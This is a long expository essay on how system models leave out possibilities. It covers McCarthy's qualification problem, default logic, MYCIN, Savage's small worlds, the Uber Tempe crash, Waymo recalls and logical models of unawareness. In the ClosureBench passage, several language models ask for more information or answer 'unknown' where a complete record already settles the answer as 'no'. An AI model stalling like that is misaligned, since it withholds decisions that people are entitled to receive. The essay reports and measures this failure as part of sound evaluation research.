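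Streets also change after the designers have finished. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) points out that previously unseen features and interactions can appear suddenly after a system's release, and concludes that engineers cannot validate such a system once and for all. When rental electric scooters appeared, for example, a model with terms for cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians had no good term for someone standing upright and moving at the speed of a bicycle. The car can itself cause change, a possibility that *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) raises for autonomous systems in general. If people learn that driverless cars always stop for them, some will start stepping into the road without looking.

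The designers could have chosen broader terms. A rule about "anything solid in the lane" would have covered scooters before anyone built one, and it may be all a car needs to decide when to brake. Broad terms are less useful for predicting where the thing will go next, because a scooter, a dog and a fallen branch move differently. Unreliable prediction of this sort contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Braking isn't always safe either, for example on a level crossing. Broad terms reduce the number of omissions that matter, but they don't make driving on a city street a closed task.

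### Why nobody can finish the list of exceptions

A designer who adds exceptions to the driving rule one by one will never finish. The computer scientist John McCarthy explained why in *Circumscription* (1980), using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone writing a rule for this can add many more conditions, until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

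McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. The usual computer model records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. That gives at most 32 situations, and a solution takes 11 crossings. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, because nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. When told there is no bridge, this person suggests a helicopter. When shown the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

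Logicians responded by letting a program assume that things are normal until it learns otherwise. Ordinary deduction cannot do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. In default logic, which Reiter published in 1980, a rule has three parts: a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If the program believes the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else it believes, it may draw the conclusion. For example:

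- Prerequisite: the timetable lists AC203 for today.
- Justification: AC203 departs.
- Conclusion: AC203 departs.

The program concludes that AC203 departs unless its facts and rules contradict that. Suppose one rule says that a flight without a crew doesn't depart. If a clerk enters that AC203 has no crew, departure is no longer consistent with the facts and rules, so the program drops the conclusion. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, has a similar effect because it assumes that the only things preventing an action are those whose existence follows from the stated facts.

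These methods solve a large part of the problem, because the rule can stay short and designers can add exceptions later. *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a lecture that McCarthy gave in the 1980s, uses the rule that birds fly. A designer can add penguins as an exception, then ostriches, then exceptions to those exceptions, without rewriting the rule.

Their limit is that an exception can block a conclusion only if the program has the terms to express it. The airline's program still has no term for airspace, so on the day Toronto's airspace closes, it concludes that AC203 departs.

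McCarthy saw that this could be partly avoided by giving the language a general term for "something that prevents the use of the boat". A clerk could then record, without naming the cause, that something prevents AC203 from departing, and the program would withdraw its conclusion. This is very useful, but somebody still has to notice the problem and enter it separately for each flight.

He also considered the suggestion that a program should treat bridges as improbable. He answered that people usually settle on the normal reading of the puzzle without first listing possible outcomes and giving a bridge some probability. A program that starts with such a list has skipped the hard part. He wrote that people can rely on circumscription's conclusions when solving a puzzle, but should treat them as conjectures in real life. Someone who met the puzzle's six travelers on a real riverbank would still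 think first about the boat, but should also look upstream for a bridge.

Language models can now do some of this reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 of them on 20 standard problems. Several did very well, but models often struggled to distinguish "birds fly", which allows exceptions, from "all birds fly", which does not. *ABD* (2026) sets a harder task. Given a default and some observations that contradict it, a model has to write a logical rule that defines the exceptions and marks as few objects as possible as abnormal. Stronger models quickly learned to write valid rules, so the benchmark also scores how few objects each rule marks. A computer checks each rule against small worlds described in a fixed vocabulary, so the task is to find the right exception among those the vocabulary can express.

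### When a missing entry means "no"

Default reasoning is safest where people have a duty to mention exceptions. In McCarthy's lecture, a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. A judge would side with the customer, because birds normally fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge would side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that.

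This suggests that a practical way to decide whether something missing from a record is really absent is to ask who would have made the entry, how they would have known, and what would happen to them if they forgot. A hospital's list of staff with pharmacy access does well on this test, but a car's record of a street does not, because nobody has the job of telling the car that a child is behind a van.

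Even when the designers know which records are complete, the program still has to use that information correctly. Many companies now use language models to read records and act on them, so it matters whether the models can do this. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested them by changing only the rule for missing information. In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record does not mention approval. May Service F go into production?

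The answer is "unknown" under an open-world rule and "no" under a closed-world rule. Under a local rule, it depends on whether the prompt says its information about permission to deploy is complete. The researchers wrote 320 scenarios and gave each one under all three rules, making 960 instances. Changing the rule can change the right answer in 192 of the scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the facts settle the answer under every rule.

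They measured overall accuracy across the 960 instances and, separately, the share of the 192 scenarios in which a model was right under all three rules. In another version, the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model asked for more information even though a complete source already meant that it should deny the request.

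| Model | Overall accuracy | Right under all three rules | Asked when it should deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program can score 70% while ignoring the rule. A program that always answers "unknown" when a fact is missing gets 672 of 960 instances right, including the controls, every open-world instance and half of the local ones. But it gets none of the 192 scenarios right under all three rules. Llama 4 Scout did barely better.

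The most common mistake was to answer "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant record complete. This wastes people's time but is at least cautious. The opposite mistake, treating absence from an incomplete record as a "no", is more worrying on an open task. When Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash made this mistake in about 30% of the cases where it should have left the matter open.

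The researchers tested none of the strongest models of late 2026, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, nearly solved the benchmark, so the failures don't show a general limit on language models. Given those failures, though, a buyer should test a particular model on cases where the closure rule changes the answer. The benchmark is also easier than real work in one important respect, since the prompt states which records are complete, while an agent in a company usually has to find that out for itself.

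### The cholera patient and the physician

A program with serious gaps in its vocabulary can still be safe if a person fills them. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and meningitis. It asked questions about the patient, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that when used as intended, it outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched specialists.

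MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

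*Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains the gap. While the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, the damaged intestines keep losing fluid, and the loss is likely to be fatal. MYCIN worked out a treatment from the answers it received but did not predict what would happen to the patient afterwards. A user could not ask it what would happen if they gave the patient penicillin. The recommendation depended on the unstated assumption that the patient would live long enough for the drug to work.

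MYCIN handled some omissions better than it handled cholera. Its designers finished before Legionnaires' disease was understood, but if a user typed a bacterium that was not on its list, the program replied "unrecognized response". That reply was unhelpful, but the physician at least knew to look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because the program recognised the bacterium but had no term for what the disease would do in the meantime.

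McCarthy said the physician in this example would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limitations. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its database up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it had no information about its own limits. When an audience member asked whether the program needed common sense too, McCarthy said the answer was not clear in MYCIN's case.

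His reply is a good one for cholera, which any physician would recognise as an emergency. It is weaker for subtler omissions, because a physician who consults a program about an unfamiliar case may not know what the program has left out. The reply also applies only while a physician reads each recommendation and has the time and authority to overrule it. If a company put the same rules into an app for patients, the task would no longer be closed. A designer who relies on a person to catch omissions should therefore include that person, and what they need to know, in the list of conditions.

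### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists also have to judge when a list of possibilities is good enough. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in 1954, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) he is unusually frank about where it applies. He defines a state of the world as a description that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. A person lists the states, works out what each available act would lead to in each state, and chooses the act with the best probability-weighted average result.

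In his example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states and three acts, the whole problem fits into a table with six entries. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage doubles the number of states to four. The same method works for any doubt the cook has thought of.

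Taken literally, the theory would require a person to make one plan for their whole life, covering every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. They have to work with small worlds, which are simplified problems that leave out most of what is going on.

Chess and the picnic are beyond the theory for different reasons. The rules of chess list every legal move, so a program can describe everything that can happen on the board, but there are far too many possible games to plan for each one. With a picnic, the difficulty is that nobody can list everything that might happen. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts games as small worlds almost by definition and concentrates on this second difficulty. He argues that nobody in science can even guess which possibilities people will later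 take seriously, and that no one would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

Savage also distinguished between two ways of making a world smaller. One is to neglect distinctions between states. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states, but someone interested only in the one brown egg can group these into two, "the brown egg is good" and "the brown egg is rotten." Each covers 2,048 of the original states, so none is left out. The other way is to ignore some states altogether, which Savage thought might be useful when a person regards them as virtually impossible.

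Neglecting a distinction can have the same effect as omitting a possibility. Under the simple driving rule, a lane with a scooter in it counts as a lane with no vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, so the car treats it the same as an empty lane, even though the best action is different.

Savage tried to state when a small world is good enough, but his condition is hard to check. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 50% likely. An umbrella is worth $10 to her if it rains and $2 if it doesn't. She can choose between a ticket that wins an umbrella if it rains and a ticket that wins one if it stays dry. The first is worth $5 to her on average and the second $1. An observer who assumes that an umbrella is worth the same to her in any weather would conclude that she thinks rain is five times as likely as dry weather, or about 83% likely. Her choices are consistent, so they wouldn't reveal the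 observer's mistake.

To rule out such errors, the difference in value between the prizes has to be the same, on average, whichever state occurs. Savage was confident that this holds for an ordinary lottery, where the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner. He thought it unlikely that anyone would be badly misled in practice, but he could find no usable test for other cases and called this "ground for caution". He believed that choosing a small world may be a matter of judgment and experience for which no one can state complete general rules. The six questions aid that judgment, but a designer who answers them all carefully can still miss the scooter.

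## Reading a failure: the Tempe crash and the robotaxi recalls of 2026

The same system failure can have different causes, and a repair for one may do nothing for another. Suppose the airline's program sells a seat on a flight that never leaves. If the reason is closed airspace, for which the program has no term, the fault is an omission. If the airline cancelled the flight, and the program has a term for "cancelled" but nobody connected the feed that reports cancellations, the fault is a recognition failure. If the database lists the flight as cancelled but the rule for selling seats doesn't check for cancellations, the fault is a wrong rule.

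A passenger at the gate can't tell these apart, but an investigator can if they have the program's vocabulary and its log from the time, and can rerun the case with the correct description entered by hand.

| Kind of failure | Could the program describe the factor? | Did its log contain the factor? | What happens in the replay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No | No | There is nothing to type in |
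| Recognition failure | Yes | No | The program acts correctly |
| Wrong rule | Yes | Yes | The program makes the same mistake |

The replay is the most useful of these because one accident can involve several faults. If the log lacks the factor, and the program still acts wrongly after someone adds it, the program has both a recognition failure and a wrong rule.

An omission can look like a recognition failure in the log, because a program often records an unlisted thing under the nearest listed term, as the mapping robot did when it marked a doorway as a wall. Whether a failure counts as an omission also depends on how precisely the investigator names the factor. A car's model may have a term for "pedestrian" but none for "pedestrian about to cross where there is no crosswalk". The investigator should look for the distinction that would have changed which action was best.

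### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one human operator on board. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

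The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. It based this prediction on a goal typical of the label and on the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

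If an object's label changed, the software ignored its tracking history and treated it as new. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. Investigators reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
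|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
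| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. At times it classified her as a stationary object in the next lane, and at other times as a bicycle riding along that lane, neither of which would have entered the car's path. She was walking across the lanes from left to right. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

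At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, which was the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The software detected an emergency, then delayed braking for one second.

Uber called this delay "action suppression." Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they built in one second for the software to check the hazard and for the operator to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

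After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Uber had limited the braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under both limits, a car at 43 mph needs about 40 metres to stop, and the woman was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. With 0.2 seconds left, the car therefore sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit her at 39 mph. The driving system had reported no sensor or system fault during the trip.

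### What Uber's model left out

The software did have a category for pedestrians, but it assigned no explicit goal to those who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's measured movement that they would cross there, if it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian. The omission was therefore limited to a person's intention to cross where there was no crosswalk, which the software had no way to represent. The NTSB described this as a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

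The crash also involved the other two kinds of fault. The software failed to recognize the woman, never labelling her a pedestrian in 5.6 seconds. Its label for her kept changing, perhaps partly because a person walking beside a bicycle looks somewhat like a cyclist. Two of its rules were also wrong. It dropped the tracking history and assumed that unidentified objects stand still, which turned the unstable label into a fatal error.

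Adding the missing goal might not have helped that night, because it would have applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the software never gave her that label. A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough without the goal, because the software could then have predicted her path from her movement. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed might also have been enough.

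This argument depends on why the software failed to label her correctly, and the NTSB gives two accounts. When describing the data, it writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. If so, the omission caused the recognition failure. In its later analysis, the agency treats the failure to identify her and the missing goal as separate limitations, and notes that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Replaying the crash with one feature changed at a time could have shown which account was right.

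Uber simulated the crash using a September 2018 version of the software with several changes. By Uber's account, the new version would have labelled her a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, preventing the crash. After the crash, Uber let the software give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere, kept the tracking history when a label changed, and removed the one-second delay. The simulation suggests that the new version would have worked, but it doesn't show which changes were necessary.

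Jaywalking was an unknown unknown in Uber's software, although the people who worked with it knew about jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Asking the operators what the car's predictions took for granted could have revealed the omission before the crash.

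### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She failed to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

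They also blamed Uber for relying so heavily on that attention. People are poor at monitoring an automated system for faults, and they get worse as the system gets more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video. The agency traced the company's weak risk assessment and poor supervision to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and her decision to cross there as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

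The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real result might have been worse. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

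In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In the 17 successful runs, the car only had to slow down enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, not stop. This suggests that Uber's braking rules mattered a great deal, even though they took effect only after the recognition failure and the bad predictions.

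The omission still matters, despite the agency's choice of probable cause. The agency argued that developers should expect gaps in a system they are still testing and have other protections ready. Uber had relied on a person to make up for the gaps in its model, as the designers of MYCIN did, but then made it easier for that person to stop paying attention.

### Flood water and school buses

Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs taxis with no operator on board, issued a series of recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. For these cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive. Waymo describes each defect in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

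The flooded-road recall is the easiest of the 2026 cases to classify. On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for such water when it should have stopped. The software's model included the hazard and the car detected it, so the fault was a wrong rule. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it kept its cars away from places and times at high risk of flooding.

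The school bus recall that Waymo filed in December 2025 shows how two sensible rules can produce a wrong one. American drivers generally must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. Waymos stopped for the buses, but some then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. When the software determined that the car might be in the way, it prioritized moving aside over staying stopped.

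Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began when a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. Engineers who checked only the features for priority vehicles would have found nothing new. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

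Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Violations that continue after a repair suggest that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, but they don't show what else is at fault. The new priorities might not work in every case, or the cars might be failing to recognise some stopped buses.

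### Closed freeway lanes

The evidence on freeway construction is harder to interpret. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the May incidents happened because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

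That "and/or" covers two kinds of failure. If a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, the rule was wrong. If it did not recognise the zone, no change to the priorities would have kept it out. Waymo left the filing's space for the cause blank. The update doesn't show which failure occurred either, because it improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. If Waymo kept a log of how each car labelled the lane as it passed the cones, that log would probably show which failure it was.

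Waymo says its cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs in the Phoenix incidents. This does not establish whether the software could represent such signs but missed these ones, or had no way to represent them.

Waymo's whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June, but its cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one incident, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November, three Waymos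 entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall over closed lanes still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

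The department's statement explains why the cars were dangerous, but not why they entered the lanes. The public evidence fits several explanations. The June update may have improved recognition of only some kinds of closure, another hazard may still have taken priority over the closure, or the software may have had no way to describe some closures.

The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break, which Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes as a moving roadblock. One or more patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear something from the road ahead. A Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past.

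The software might have had no term for a traffic break, or it might have had one and failed to recognise this example. It might also have recognised the police cars but treated them like any other slow vehicles. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he saw police cars swerving with their lights on and stayed behind them. Recognising "swerving police cars" led him to the same action as recognising a traffic break would have, much as "anything solid in the lane" would have covered a scooter.

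### When an officer goes out of sight

The other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

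The software evidently recognised the officer's signals at first, since the car followed them, but it had difficulty once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver assumes that an officer who disappears behind a truck is still there and that the last instruction still holds.

One possible explanation is an omission. If the software could describe only what officers were signalling at that moment, it could not store an instruction that stayed in force while the officer was hidden. Another is that the software could store the instruction but lost track of the officer, perhaps treating the same person as someone new afterwards, much as Uber's software did when a label changed. A wrong rule could also have caused the failure, such as one that returned the car to obeying the traffic lights whenever no officer was visible. Such a rule would misapply the closed-world assumption by treating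 an officer the car could not see as absent.

The brief public description doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different repair. Better cameras, for example, would do little for a car that had no way to remember an instruction. Engineers could tell the cases apart by replaying the scene with the officer's position and last signal entered by hand. If the software had nowhere to enter a standing instruction, the problem would be an omission from its model, but if it accepted the instruction and drove on anyway, the problem would be a wrong rule.

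### Rules that nobody wrote

A "wrong rule" in these recalls may have been learned rather than written by a programmer. Engineers train much of the software in modern driving systems on examples of driving instead of writing out what to do in each case. Waymo's filings describe what its cars did, and in some cases which priorities were wrong, but not which parts of the software were learned.

Learned software can have the same three kinds of fault. It can lack a term for something, as the cat-and-dog classifier lacked one for a fox. It can also miss an example of something it has a label for, or learn the wrong response to something it identifies correctly. As the August 2025 release showed, improving one part of a system can change how another part behaves. This can happen whether or not either part was learned.

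The faults are harder for an investigator to tell apart in some learned software, which goes from camera images to steering and braking without producing a readable list of objects. Such software has no vocabulary to inspect and no place to type in a correction. An engineer can still run pairs of test scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether an officer steps behind a truck or walks away. If the car behaves the same way in both, it is not using a distinction that matters. To find out whether the software failed to represent the distinction or represented it without using it, the engineer would also need a way to examine what the software computes internally.

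### Waymo's overall crash rate

According to Rivers, Waymo, whose cars had these failures, says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company bases its claims on what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. The quality of the comparison depends on whether the two groups drove on similar roads in similar conditions, but a reduction that large would be a strong reason to prefer a Waymo to an average driver for ordinary trips.

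A car can have a low crash rate even if its model has serious omissions, because most driving is routine. It could be far safer than a human driver on a normal street and much worse at a closed freeway lane, and its overall crash rate would hardly reflect the difference. Many of the incidents behind the recalls would not count toward a crash rate, since Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents or in those behind the 2025 school-bus recall. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act until a car hit someone, such as a construction worker.

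The recalls can also mislead in the other direction, making Waymo's cars look worse than they may be when there are no human figures for comparison. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but their mistakes don't lead to recalls. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the 2025 recall.

A fleet's cars also share software, so if one Waymo misreads a row of cones, another is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. Five incidents occurred at Phoenix construction zones in one day in April, and seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day in May. Shared software also makes repairs faster. In June, Waymo sent its construction-zone update to all its driverless cars in 13 days, although the update was not enough to prevent the incidents that autumn.

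## Allowing in the model for what is not on its list

Asking the people who work with a system won't reveal every omission, so it would help if a model could include the statement that it may be incomplete. The airline's program could then give a 2% chance to "something we have no term for has grounded this flight". Economists and logicians have studied whether a model can include such a statement without contradiction, and statisticians have studied what probability to assign it.

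### A theorem about unawareness

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind, rather than being uncertain whether it holds. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls it a lack of conception, not a lack of information. Suppose a client hires a builder without ever thinking that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. The client doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say the client knows that they don't know.

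The example comes from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), who asked in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* whether an ordinary state space can describe such a person. They write Ω for the set of all states. An event E is any set of states, such as all those in which the regulations forbid the driveway. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E holds, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. ¬ means "not", ∩ means "and", ∅ is the empty set, and A ⊆ B means that B holds in every state where A does.

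The theorem needs four conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it holds, and doesn't know that they don't know | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | An agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |
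| Necessitation | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state | K(Ω) = Ω |

Each looks reasonable, but together they rule out unawareness. Schipper gives the proof in one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the client is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, the client is also unaware of being unaware. Plausibility then implies that the client doesn't know the fact "I don't know that I am unaware of the regulations." But by KU introspection, that fact is true in every state, so it is the same event as Ω. The client therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. So there is no state in which the client is unaware of anything.

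Dropping necessitation is not enough to avoid the problem. Dekel and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the condition that if E guarantees F, anyone who knows E also knows F. If monotonicity replaces necessitation, an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing at all. They then try a weaker form of necessitation, in which an agent who is aware of an event knows obvious truths about it, such as "if the flight is late, it is late". Under this condition, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

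Some economists had hoped that an ordinary state space could describe unawareness if agents reasoned imperfectly. Dekel and colleagues test this with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a strange dog comes. One night both animals are quiet. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson still thinks it possible that a human came, that a dog came, or that nobody did. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because in one of the states he considers possible, the dog barked and he knew. He therefore seems to be unaware of the human intruder, but the same calculation shows that he is aware of being unaware of it, which violates AU introspection.

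The theorem concerns unawareness of a particular event. Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that Watson knows there is *something* he is unaware of, so the airline's general admission is still possible. But an ordinary state space cannot record that a given person or program lacks a given possibility. A designer would need to record this to model, for example, a physician who knows about fluid loss working with a program that has no term for it.

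### What each reply gives up

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) keep all four conditions but drop the background assumption that every statement is either true or false in every state. They replace the single state space with several, arranged in layers from richer vocabularies to poorer ones.

Schipper illustrates the layers with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off the price but not of an innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought only of the innovation. The top layer has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. The middle layer has two spaces of two states each, one describing only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The bottom layer has a single state that describes neither. Whatever the true state is, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit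 space possible, and in those states "there is an innovation" is neither true nor false.

This blocks the proof, because "The owner doesn't know that they are unaware of the innovation" is now true only in the states that can describe the innovation, and not every state can. The owner can therefore fail to know this statement and still know everything that is true throughout the model. In symbols, the chain that used to end in ∅ now ends in U(E), so there is no contradiction.

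The layers represent a missing term in a vocabulary well, but only someone who knows about both the lawsuit and the innovation can draw them. The owner's part of the picture shows what the buyer is unaware of, but not what the owner is unaware of. The owner thinks the shares are worth $80 or $100 each and the buyer thinks they are worth $100 or $120, so both are happy to trade if the buyer offers $100 a share.

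Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep a single state space but drop the requirement that the conditions hold in every state. Some states represent situations the modeller wants to make predictions about, while others only record what the agent considers possible. For example, an economist modelling rational players who doubt each other's rationality needs states in which the players are irrational, but doesn't predict that anyone will be. Fritz and Lederman argue that the conditions on unawareness need to hold only in the first group, which they call real states. They give a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout and the other conditions hold in the one real state, where the agent is unaware of something. In one of the other two states, the agent knows that they are unaware of it. "The agent doesn't know that they are unaware"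 is therefore no longer the same event as Ω, and the proof fails.

Another of their models comes closest to the admission the airline wants. In each of its four states the agent is unaware of something, but there is no event that the agent is unaware of in all four. An agent who considers all four states possible therefore knows that they are unaware of something, but not what it is.

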